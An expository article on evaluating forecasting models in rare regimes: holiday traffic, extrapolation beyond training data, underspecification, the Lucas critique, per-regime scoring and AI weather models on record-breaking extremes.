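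A loose prior can also cause errors. With λ near zero, the estimate is the average of the past examples, so if there is only one, the estimate includes the effect of whatever else happened that day. A snowstorm on the only Christmas in the records would become part of the Christmas effect. It is difficult to choose the right strength for the prior by testing on held-back data when each holiday appears there only once or twice. Taylor and Letham doubt that most series are long enough to tune even the settings for trend changes and seasonal patterns this way, and they leave adjustments to the analyst.

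Like Prophet, any model that penalises the square of an effect's size shrinks rare effects more than common ones. Many regression models and neural networks use this penalty.

### Beyond the range of the data

More years of records include more Christmases, but the records may still contain no hour like the one in the earlier example, when a bridge closure sent 2,400 vehicles past a counter whose highest reading had been 1,800. A model's prediction for such an hour depends on how the model is built.

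A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flow is above 1,500, and gives each final group the average outcome of the training cases in it. Every flow above the highest threshold falls into the same group and gets the same prediction. XGBoost and other tree ensembles combine many trees, but a sum of constants is still a constant, so their predictions also stay constant beyond the range of the training data.

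Many neural networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. The graph of a ReLU is flat on one side of a bend and a sloping straight line on the other. The graph of a network of ReLUs is a chain of straight pieces that continues in a straight line after the last bend.

Suppose the delay on a road, in minutes, is u², where u is the hourly flow divided by 600. The training data cover flows of 600, 1,200 and 1,800. A tree with one group for each flow fits them perfectly, and so does a network with three units:

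f(u) = max(0, u) + 2 max(0, u − 1) + 2 max(0, u − 2)

| Flow (vehicles an hour) | Actual delay | Tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,800 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2,400 | 16 | 9 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 9 | 19 |

The straight line does better here because the delay keeps rising. If the task were instead to predict how many vehicles get through a junction that can handle only 1,800 an hour, the flat prediction would be right and the straight line would predict too many vehicles.

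A ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, so its predictions must eventually follow a straight line in any direction. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that this happens quickly for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps. Outside the training range, their predictions soon approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. Such a network can therefore match a relation beyond its data only if the relation is close to linear there. In experiments, networks extrapolated linear relations well under many training settings.

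*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that this success also requires sufficiently diverse training data, and that the theorem covers only ReLU units. Many current networks use smoother units, such as the GELU. In a measurement, the predictions of a GELU network did not level off on either side, although a single GELU approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other. This is probably because a trained network contains units facing in both directions.

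A developer can also decide the shape in advance. Prophet offers two kinds of trend. One continues at a constant rate. The other levels off at a capacity, C:

g(t) = C / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

where k is the growth rate and m sets the timing. The analyst supplies C, for instance from an estimate of the size of a market, because a series that is still growing fast contains little information about where it will stop.

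### Models that tie on ordinary data

The network in the delay example was one of many that fit the training data perfectly. Adding a fourth unit, c × max(0, u − 3), leaves the forecast unchanged at flows up to 1,800 for any c, but adds c minutes at 2,400. The forecast there is exactly right with c = 2 and as flat as the tree's with c = −5. No test on flows up to 1,800 can distinguish these two networks.

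D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-back data from the training conditions. Incidental choices, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting state, then determine which model the developer gets.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic in a population of N people. S people are still susceptible and I are infected. Each infected person passes the disease on at rate β and stays infectious for D days on average, so

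dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible and S/N is close to 1. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data reveal only that difference. Take β = 0.3 with D = 10, and β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. The share of people infected at the peak, however, depends on the product R = βD:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R) / R

For the first pair, R is 3 and the peak is about 30% of the population. For the second, R is 1.4 and the peak is below 5%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data and found forecasts that matched those data identically but had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for D. They had generated the data from the model's own equations, so the form of the model could not have caused the difference.

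D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real data from the UK Biobank, a large British medical database. They studied polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait, in this case the pressure inside the eye, by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are often so strongly correlated that developers keep only one from each cluster, and the choice hardly affects the score's accuracy. The team built 1,000 scores with different choices, trained them on mostly British participants and tested them on both British and "non-British" ones.

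All 1,000 scores had similar errors on the British test set, but their errors varied far more on the other group. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135 (95% interval 0.070 to 0.20), where 1 would mean the scores ranked in the same order on both tests and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. A widely used rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choices on British participants and no better on the others.

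We should partly expect a low correlation when the models nearly tie on one of the tests, because the small differences between their scores are mostly noise. The experiment shows that picking the top scorer from a group of nearly equal models is little better than picking one at random. A model that is much better on ordinary data may well be better in other conditions too, so the result does not rule out accuracy on ordinary data as a guide.

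Large neural networks have the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting numbers, and accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, on this network and on others for medical images, language and patient records. In every field, they found that copies that scored almost the same on ordinary tests behaved differently on the stress tests, though they describe some of the evidence as subtle.

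As with genetic variants, a model can be unable to separate the effects of two holiday inputs. Suppose Christmas is the only holiday in a road's records, and the model has both a holiday flag and an input for the day of the year. The model could attribute the drop of 400 vehicles to the flag, to 25 December or partly to each, and every division fits the records equally well. Its forecast for a holiday on 1 May could be anything from 600, if it attributes the whole drop to the flag, to 1,000, if it attributes the whole drop to the date. Records with several different holidays narrow this range.

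### People who respond to the change

A relation can also change because the people behind it make new decisions. Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique, after Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The economic models of the time had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x includes government policy, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data. To forecast the effect of a new policy, they changed x and kept θ.

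Lucas objected that θ summarises how people and firms decide what to buy, produce and invest. Their best decisions depend on their expectations, which depend on the policy. Changing the policy therefore changes θ as well as x, so a model that has fitted the past well may be wrong about the new policy.

His clearest example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by treating every tax change as permanent, but governments used such credits as a temporary stimulus. A firm that expects a credit to end next year has a reason to buy now, and one that expects a credit to start next year has a reason to wait. Let p be the chance that a credit now in force continues next year, and q the chance that one starts if there is none. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the capital that firms want by an amount proportional to

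1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the yearly cost of capital and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. For a permanent credit that firms never expected, p is 1 and q is 0, and the expression reduces to r + δ. With r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, that is 0.29. For a credit that comes often and never lasts, p is 0 and q is 1, and the expression is 1.99, or about seven times as large. In a more realistic case, where the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, the effect is 4.5 times the standard estimate. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays.

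He applied the same reasoning to the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for employment and output to be higher when inflation is higher. In his model, firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected:

output = normal output + a × (inflation − expected inflation)

While average inflation stays constant, there is a steady link between inflation and output in the data. If a government tries to exploit this link by raising inflation permanently, expected inflation rises by the same amount and the extra output disappears. Keynesian economists disputed this explanation of why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

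Lucas himself thought the claim mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting, where forecasters already corrected their models by adjusting a constant whenever recent forecasts had been consistently too high or too low. The claim does matter in the short term when a policy changes behaviour at once, as with an income tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary.

A road authority could face the same problem. Suppose it knows from experience how much traffic increases when it permanently lowers a toll, and it now plans to waive the toll for a single Friday. Drivers who would have travelled on Thursday or Saturday have a reason to travel on Friday instead. A permanent cut gives them no such reason, so an estimate based on past permanent cuts will probably be too low for that Friday and too high for the days on either side.

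### What would cure each cause

Developers often respond to a bad forecast by collecting more data. If the new records have the same inputs and cover the same range and mix of conditions as the old ones, they reliably help with only one of these causes.

| Cause | Cure | Effect of more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | An input that separates the regimes | None: the forecast settles at 984 |
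| Too few examples | More cases of the rare regime, or pooling with similar days | Helps, but slowly |
| Inputs beyond the range | Data from the new range, or an assumption about the shape of the relation | None |
| Several models that tie | Data from conditions where they differ, or outside knowledge | Little or none |
| People respond to a change | An assumption about how people decide, or data from after the change | None |

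Using outside knowledge is often easier than waiting for rare conditions to occur. For epidemics, D'Amour and colleagues note that researchers use studies of patients to estimate how long infection lasts, and studies of contact between people to estimate how fast it spreads. These constraints need not make a model less accurate on ordinary data, since they narrow the choice among models that are already equally accurate on that data.

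Assumptions about behaviour are riskier. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* responds to Lucas by simulating policies in existing economic models, assuming that people form rational expectations. If they don't, this assumption can introduce a new error into the simulation. Lucas also thought such forecasts could work only for policies that follow a rule people know and understand. He doubted that any conceivable model could forecast the response to a series of unannounced, improvised decisions.

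Training the same model several times with different random seeds can help tell the causes apart. If the copies agree on ordinary days but differ widely on holidays, the training data do not determine what the model should predict on a holiday. If they are all wrong by about the same amount, the cause is more likely a missing variable or a relation that has changed. But agreement between copies does not mean they are right. A hundred tree ensembles trained on flows of up to 1,800 vehicles an hour would all predict a delay of about nine minutes at 2,400 vehicles an hour, when the true delay is sixteen minutes.

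## Measuring error regime by regime

Comparing copies of a model can show that their predictions for holidays differ, but measuring how wrong those predictions are requires outcomes from real holidays. Most published scores average the errors on holidays with those on all other days.

### What an overall score leaves out

Kreusel and colleagues published overall scores as well as separate ones for holidays and other days, so anyone can work out what the averaging does. Without calendar features, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.6542 overall, 2.1180 on holidays and 0.6021 on other days. If w is the share of forecasts that fall on holidays, then

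0.6542 = 2.1180w + 0.6021(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.0521 / 1.5159, or about 3.4%. That is 12 or 13 days a year. (The figure is approximate because the scores are averages over nine datasets with slightly different numbers of holidays.) The error on those days is three and a half times the error on other days, yet it raises the overall score by only 0.05.

The table adds two of the calendar encodings.

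| Encoding for TimesFM-3 | All days | Holidays | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calendar features | 0.6542 | 2.1180 | 0.6021 |
| Cyclic, with flag | 0.6263 | 1.3128 | 0.6014 |
| Holiday as Sunday | 0.6275 | 0.9969 | 0.6134 |

Treating holidays as Sundays cuts the holiday error by 53% and the overall error by 4%. The cyclic encoding scores better overall by 0.0012, so a developer who chose by overall score would pick it and get a holiday error 32% higher than with the Sunday encoding. The cyclic encoding scores better overall because it is slightly better on the many ordinary days, and one or two more holidays a year would reverse the ranking.

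The Madrid traffic data are a sharper example. TimesFM-3 got its best overall score there, 0.522, with the ordinal encoding, but its holiday error was 2.04. The Sunday encoding scored slightly worse overall, at 0.530, but cut the holiday error to 0.99.

Choosing by overall score is not always a mistake. It is the right method for a user to whom a unit of error costs the same on every day. Many users are not in that position, and the overall score gives them no way to apply their own costs. Separate scores do, and they also point to a better option. Since the date is known in advance, a forecaster could use the cyclic encoding on ordinary days and the Sunday encoding on holidays. The overall error would then be about 0.966 × 0.6014 + 0.034 × 0.9969, or 0.615, which is lower than any single encoding achieved with this model. (That is slightly optimistic, because it picks the encodings using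 the same days that it scores.)

### How many holidays a test needs

Separate scores for holidays rest on very few days. The 12 holidays in Madrid's test year contain 288 hourly forecasts, but these count as only 12 independent observations because errors on the same day tend to share a cause. If a forecast is too high at 8 a.m. on Labour Day because people stayed at home, it will probably be too high at 9 a.m. for the same reason.

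Take an invented model whose average error over 12 holidays is 40 vehicles an hour, with a standard deviation of 20 from one holiday to the next. The 95% confidence interval for its holiday error is

40 ± 2.20 × 20 / √12 = 40 ± 13

where 2.20 is the usual multiplier for a sample of 12. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 53. An analyst who wrongly treated the 288 hours as independent, with a standard deviation of 28 between hours, would report 40 ± 3. Narrowing the correct interval to ± 5 takes about 64 holidays, or more than five years of records, and holiday traffic may itself change in that time.

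Adding sensors helps less than it seems to, because a holiday affects all the roads in a city at once. The nine datasets of Kreusel and colleagues also share holidays. Two record New York in 2025 and three record German power lines over the same twelve months, so the nine contain only about 75 distinct holidays.

An analyst needs fewer holidays to compare two models than to measure the error of one, provided that both models forecast the same days. If a second model has an average error of 30 and the same standard deviation as the first, the intervals for their average errors overlap. But a holiday that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, so the analyst should calculate the difference between their errors on each holiday before averaging. If those differences average 10 with a standard deviation of 8, the interval for the improvement is 10 ± 5, and the second model is clearly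 better.

None of these intervals is much use for judging rare, very large errors, which can occur on holidays, as they did at the university building in Delft. Twelve holidays without a serious failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, since a model that fails seriously on 22% of holidays has about a 5% chance of getting through 12 without one (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

### The holidays in standard traffic benchmarks

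Researchers usually compare traffic models on records much shorter than a year. In *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2017) put together two sets of five-minute speed readings: METR-LA, from 207 detectors on freeways in Los Angeles County, and PEMS-BAY, from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, count both among the field's de facto standards, along with four sets of Californian traffic readings, PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08. Papers on new models, such as *ST-GFM* (2026) and *GAS-PFN* (2026), still report scores on them.

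The published end dates for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY disagree. Li and colleagues give 30 June 2012 for METR-LA and 31 May 2017 for PEMS-BAY. *LargeST* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives 27 June 2012 and 30 June 2017, with 34,272 and 52,116 readings per sensor. The later paper must be right, because 34,272 readings are exactly 119 days, and 52,116 are 181 days less one hour, probably the hour that the clocks skip in March.

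Researchers normally test on the last 20% of each record. For METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, they train on the first 70% and use the 10% in between to make choices such as when to stop training (validation). Combining the dates from Liu and colleagues with a calendar of US federal holidays gives the following.

| Benchmark | Whole record | Test period | Federal holidays in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 1 March–27 June 2012 | 4–27 June | None |
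| PEMS-BAY | 1 January–30 June 2017 | 25 May–30 June | Memorial Day |
| PEMS03 | 1 September–30 November 2018 | 12–30 November | Thanksgiving, and the evening of the Veterans Day holiday |
| PEMS04 | 1 January–28 February 2018 | 17–28 February | Presidents' Day |
| PEMS07 | 1 May–6 August 2017 | 18 July–6 August | None |
| PEMS08 | 1 July–31 August 2016 | 19–31 August | None |

METR-LA contains only one federal holiday, Memorial Day on 28 May 2012, and it falls in the validation period. Models are therefore neither trained nor tested on a federal holiday, so their test scores don't measure how well they perform on one.

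PEMS-BAY's test set covers 36 days, including one holiday, Memorial Day. That day supplies up to 93,600 readings (325 sensors, 288 readings each), but nobody can estimate from a single holiday how much errors vary between holidays. The holiday also has little effect on the overall score. For forecasts one hour ahead, the mean absolute error on PEMS-BAY was 2.07 miles an hour for the network of Li and colleagues and 1.95 for the one in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling* (2019). If a model's error doubled on Memorial Day, its overall score would rise by about 0.06, or half the gap between those two networks. None of the six records includes any part of December, so none can be used to measure errors at Christmas.

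Holidays may be easy for these models. They forecast at most an hour ahead from the latest readings, and on a quiet road nearly everyone drives at the normal free-flowing speed. The benchmarks can't confirm this either. Models seem to score well on them mainly by continuing the recent past along the usual daily pattern. Martin and colleagues found that well-tuned linear models, each using only one sensor's readings and the time of day, substantially narrowed the gap to networks that combine readings from many sensors.

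Longer records exist. LargeST itself covers 8,600 Californian sensors from 2017 to 2021, and Liu and colleagues suggest using its pandemic years to study abrupt changes. Their own comparison of models used only 2019, with the last 20% as the test period, which works out to 20 October to 31 December. That period includes Veterans Day, Thanksgiving and Christmas, and the training data contain no earlier example of these holidays because they stop in early August. This could have been a good test of unfamiliar holidays, but Liu and colleagues broke the errors down by how far ahead the forecast looked, not by type of day, so the errors on the three holidays are averaged in with those on other days.

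### Designing a test for rare regimes

A test should first split the data by time. If a developer assigns five-minute readings to training and test at random, the model can train on 8:00 and 8:10 on Memorial Day and then be tested on 8:05. Assigning whole days at random, as *Temporal Graph Neural Networks for Irregular Data* (2023) did with METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, removes that problem but still lets a model train on days later than the ones it has to forecast. If the data included a lasting break such as a pandemic, most of the days after it would be in the training data, and the test would not measure how the model performs when the break arrives.

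With a split by time, though, the holidays in the test depend on where the cut falls. Testing on at least a full year solves this, with the starting point of the forecast moving forward day by day, as Kreusel and colleagues did. A model that needs training can be retrained along the way, using only earlier data.

The results should then list the error for each regime, along with its confidence interval and the number of separate occasions. It helps to include the error of a simple forecast, such as last week's values, in the same regime. If the simple forecast does just as badly on holidays, they may be hard to predict, but if it does much better, the problem is probably in the model.

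When there are many regimes, a developer can also report the worst one:

E_worst = max(e₁, e₂, …)

The overall error is a weighted average of the regime errors, so it can never exceed the worst-regime error, whatever the mix of days. For the road with errors of 40 on ordinary days and 400 on holidays, the worst-regime error is 400, and it stays 400 in a week with two holidays.

However, small samples easily distort the maximum. If ten regimes all have a true error of 40, and each is measured on 12 days with the standard deviation of 20 used above, the highest of the ten measurements will be about 49 on average by chance alone. Dividing the same data into more regimes makes the distortion worse, so it is sensible to set a minimum number of occasions per regime and to choose the regimes before looking at the errors.

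These measurements cover regimes that the model has had some chance to learn. To estimate its error in a new regime, a developer can remove every case of one regime from the training and validation data, train the model, test it on the removed cases, and repeat for each regime.

For example, three holidays reduce a road's morning traffic by 400, 350 and 150 vehicles, and the model estimates one shared holiday effect as their average.

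| Holiday | True drop | Error when all three are in training | Error when this holiday is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 150 |
| B | 350 | 50 | 75 |
| C | 150 | 150 | 225 |

With all three holidays in the training data, the shared effect is 300 and the average error is 100. When holiday A is left out, the estimate is 250, the average of the other two drops, and the model misses A by 150. Leaving out each holiday in turn gives an average error of 150, which is a better estimate of the model's error on a holiday the city has just introduced.

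The removal has to be thorough. If a model takes last week's values as inputs, a deleted holiday will reappear in them a week later unless the developer removes those inputs too. Users of a time-series foundation model can't do this fully because they can't remove holidays from its pretraining data. Even when the removal is complete, the developer can leave out only regimes that someone has already recorded, and the next new one may resemble none of them.

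### Scoring sudden changes

Crashes and sudden jams don't fall on known dates, so some researchers look for them in the traffic readings. *An Empirical Experiment on Deep Learning Models for Predicting Traffic Data* (2021) scored several models only on stretches where speeds changed abruptly. In *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction*, Kralj, Giaretta and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a metric called Sudden Event Prediction Accuracy (SEPA).

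SEPA counts an event when the speed at a sensor differs by at least 20 miles an hour from a reading in the previous hour, whether traffic has slowed down or recovered. After each event the count pauses for half an hour at that sensor, so that one jam does not count many times. A forecast gets the event right if it is within 10 miles an hour of the actual speed at that moment, and

SEPA = events forecast correctly / all events

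To show why this differs from an average error, Kralj and colleagues built two artificial forecasts for PEMS-BAY from the true speeds. One was perfect except at sudden events, where it was always wrong. The other always had a small random error that stayed within the tolerance.

| Artificial forecast | Mean absolute error (miles an hour) | SEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only at sudden events | 0.09 | 0% |
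| Slightly wrong all the time | 1.53 | 100% |

The metric also distinguished between real models. Kralj and colleagues divided the sensors into groups, each with its own local computer, and trained networks with and without readings from neighbouring groups. In one set-up on PEMS-BAY, the mean absolute error one hour ahead was 2.75 miles an hour either way, but the networks got 34.1% of sudden events right with neighbouring readings and 29.9% without them. Neighbouring readings raised this score by 3 to 7 percentage points in all 12 comparisons at that horizon. Readings from other roads probably matter most when a jam is spreading. Sudden events were about 0.3% of the PEMS-BAY validation readings, so the improvement barely changes the average error. Even with neighbouring readings, the networks missed about two thirds of sudden events an hour ahead.

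SEPA evaluates forecasts only when a sudden change really happened. This is a serious gap, because a model isn't penalized for predicting jams that never come. Counting recoveries as well as slowdowns partly corrects for this, since a model that always predicted a jam would miss the recoveries. But a model that predicts too many jams at busy times could still raise its score overall.

### The forecaster's dilemma

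In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch and colleagues point out that people tend to judge forecasts after a disaster. If they judge only then, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and an honest forecaster has to choose between being accurate and being rated well.

On a hypothetical road, the morning delay is 10 minutes on a normal day and 50 minutes when there is a jam. The weather service issues a storm warning on 20 of 100 evenings. Jams occur on 8 of the 20 mornings after a warning and on 2 of the other 80. An honest forecaster predicts the average delay in each case, which is 26 minutes after a warning (10 + 0.4 × 40) and 11 minutes otherwise (10 + 0.025 × 40). A second forecaster predicts 50 minutes every day. The table gives each forecaster's root mean squared error in minutes.

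| Days scored | Honest forecast | Always 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 days | 10.4 | 37.9 |
| The 10 days with jams | 27.7 | 0 |
| The 20 days with warnings | 19.6 | 31.0 |

Scored only on jams, the useless forecast is perfect. Scored on the days with warnings, which are also unusual days, the honest forecast wins.

The honest forecaster also looks biased when someone sorts the days by outcome, even though the forecasts were exactly right on average, both after warnings and without them. On the 10 days with jams, the average forecast was 23 minutes and the delay was 50, so the forecaster seems to play down danger. On the other 90 days, the average forecast was 13 minutes and the delay was 10, so the forecaster seems to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the same point about retail. When a manager finds the strawberries sold out by midday and asks whether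 the forecast predicted it, even a well-calibrated forecast will seem to have been too low.

Defining regimes by what the forecaster could have known when making the forecast avoids this problem. Public holidays and storm warnings qualify, but a record temperature does not, since only the outcome shows that it is a record. Crashes qualify if the test starts when someone reports them. *CASTANET* (Kitahara, Shirakami and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to traffic queues in Tokyo. Its model receives current accident reports as an input, and the paper reports the model's error after accidents separately from its overall error. Accidents occurred in only 0.01% of samples. The model's root mean squared error was 4.0% lower overall than the best competing model's, and 10.1% lower after accidents than that of the best cut-down version of itself. The two percentages use different comparison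 models, so they do not show that the advantage over competitors was larger after accidents.

This rule conflicts slightly with the idea that behaviour defines a regime. In Melbourne, the unusual working days at the end of December 2019 stood out only in the traffic counts. If an analyst scored a model on every day with strangely low traffic, they would be sorting by outcome, and a model that always forecast low traffic would do well. "Working days between Christmas and New Year" describes nearly the same days, which can be identified from a calendar alone. A developer can write that definition down before the forecasts are made, and then has to include any such day on which traffic turns out to be normal.

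## Conditions beyond the historical record: AI weather forecasts

A forecaster can usually find one or two earlier examples of an unusual holiday, but a temperature that breaks the local record has no earlier example at that place. Meteorologists are well placed to study such cases because they have decades of global data and can run two very different kinds of model on the same days.

### Equations and learned models

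A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in short time steps. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write its basic step as

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

where x is the state of the global atmosphere, NN is the network and Δt is often 6 to 24 hours. Feeding each result back into the network extends the forecast by another step. The training data are about 40 years of reanalysis, usually a dataset called ERA5, which combines past observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the weather everywhere. Most learned models also start from conditions that a physics-based model helped to estimate. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that AI shifts the need for physics-based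 modelling without removing it.

Physics-based weather models use equations of motion, which still hold when a temperature passes its old record. They do have weaknesses in extreme weather, because they approximate processes smaller than a grid cell, such as the rising air in a thunderstorm. A learned model, by contrast, relies only on its training data.

A local record may be ordinary weather somewhere else. Temperatures of 40 °C broke records in London in July 2022 but are normal on a summer afternoon in Baghdad. A network trained on data from the whole globe has many examples of such heat to learn from, though none from London.

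### Hiding storms from a model

A developer can test extrapolation directly by removing the extremes from the training data, as in the earlier example of leaving out one holiday. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe two such experiments in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. In one, from 2019, Scher and Messori trained a neural network on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce a chaotic looping pattern. The network reproduced the pattern almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very poorly on any part they had removed from the training data.

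Sun and colleagues tried the same approach with real weather in 2025. They trained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, without strong tropical cyclones. The resulting model was poor at predicting Category 5 storms, the top class on the hurricane scale.

Two newer learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast Dubai's extreme rainfall in 2024 up to eight days ahead, even though it was roughly twice the highest amount in the training data for the region. This seems to conflict with the FourCastNet result. In a later study, Sun and colleagues attribute the Dubai forecasts to dynamically similar events in other parts of the world, an effect they call translocation. If they are right, the two results are compatible, because FourCastNet had no strong cyclones to learn from, while the newer models could learn from similar storms elsewhere. But this explanation depends on which past storms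 count as similar.

StormGen, a rainfall generator, did better in a removal experiment. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes how its developers held back 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave StormGen the initial rainfall of each hidden storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one. Many of the 32 versions it generated for each storm were more extreme than anything in the training data. A learned model can therefore produce storms outside its training range, at least when instructed to produce an extreme one, but a forecaster also has to work out whether an extreme storm is coming.

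### A ranking that reverses

Removal experiments are expensive because they require retraining. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, instead looked for records that fell after the training period. For each grid cell s and calendar month m, they took the highest value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017:

r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m

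Any temperature in the test years, 2018 and 2020, that exceeded the threshold for its month counted as a heat record. Wind records were defined in the same way, and cold records used the lowest temperature instead of the highest. An exceptionally mild January day therefore also counts as a heat record.

In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. The data cover 244,450 land cells with two readings a day, so only about one case in 1,100 was a heat record, and these cases barely affected the overall error. The heat records also came from far fewer separate events, since one heat wave can break records in many neighbouring cells for several days.

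Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four are deterministic, giving a single value for each place and time. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models were better at wind. On record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every lead time. The gap was largest at short lead times and smaller beyond five days. The same reversal appeared in 2018.

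The learned models also predicted too few records. Their forecasts were too cool on record hot days, too warm on record cold days and too calm on record windy days, and the errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues compare the learned models' behaviour to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and see this as strong evidence that the models have trouble extrapolating.

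They knew that choosing cases by their outcome could introduce the forecaster's dilemma, so they also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES was again more accurate.

### What averaging does to a record

Two replies from October 2026 dispute this interpretation: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026). Both start from how developers train deterministic models. Training usually penalises squared error, so the forecast that scores best is the average of the possible outcomes, like the forecast of 984 vehicles on the road when the holiday variable was hidden. HRES is a single physical simulation, and nothing pulls it towards the average.

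An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose afternoon temperatures in one month follow a bell curve with an average of 25 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the record is 40 °C. One forecast varies as much as the real temperature and has a correlation of 0.9 with it. A second forecaster takes each of these forecasts and moves it a tenth of the way towards 25 °C. On days when the temperature reaches y, the average forecasts are

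original: 25 + 0.9 × (y − 25)

averaged: 25 + 0.81 × (y − 25)

| Days scored | Original forecast | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days, root mean squared error | 2.24 °C | 2.18 °C |
| Days of 40 °C, average shortfall | 1.5 °C | 2.9 °C |
| Days of 43 °C, average shortfall | 1.8 °C | 3.4 °C |

The two forecasts contain the same information. The averaged one is slightly better overall but much worse on record days, and its shortfall grows linearly with the margin by which the record is broken. Averaging can therefore produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found, so that pattern alone is not enough to conclude that a model cannot extrapolate.

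Averaging doesn't explain all of the results, though. The gap between HRES and the learned models was largest at short lead times, when averaging should matter least. Forecasts a day or two ahead are accurate, so there is little uncertainty to average over. If the correlation in the example rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the shortfalls at 40 °C are only 0.15 and 0.30 °C.

Part of that gap may come from the choice of reference data. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, scoring all the models against the same reference each time. For heat and cold records identified in ERA5, two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against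 ERA5, but HRES performed best when they were all scored against the HRES analysis. HRES also performed best in a test where Zhang and colleagues used the HRES analysis as the common reference. Scoring against that analysis may favour HRES because both come from the same system.

The result for wind is more robust. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models for every combination of references and every lead time that Van Velthoven and colleagues tried. But when measured against ERA5, the learned models did better in cases where both they and HRES had forecast a record.

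### Judging the chance of a record

For a warning service, the average outcome may matter less than the chance of an extreme one. A forecast can average 38 °C and still give a 20% chance of passing a record of 40 °C. Probabilistic models estimate such chances by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same day. If 10 of 50 forecasts pass the record, the estimated chance is 20%.

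The Brier score measures how good these chances are:

Brier score = mean (p − o)²

where p is the forecast chance and o is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 when the record falls and 0.04 when it stands. Lower is better, and an honest chance gives the best expected score. Because the average includes days without records, always predicting a record scores very badly.

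Wessel and colleagues used this score to evaluate forecasts of heat on land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, two probabilistic learned models, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. They also tested a version of that ensemble with a standard statistical correction, fitted to its errors in 2018 and 2019. They counted a record as broken when the HRES analysis exceeded the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017.

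| Forecast | Brier score for heat records, compared with the physics ensemble (three days ahead) | Records hotter than every member (up to five days ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% lower | 9% to 17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% lower | 11% to 21% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% lower | 9% to 16% |
| Physics ensemble | – | 39% to 45% |

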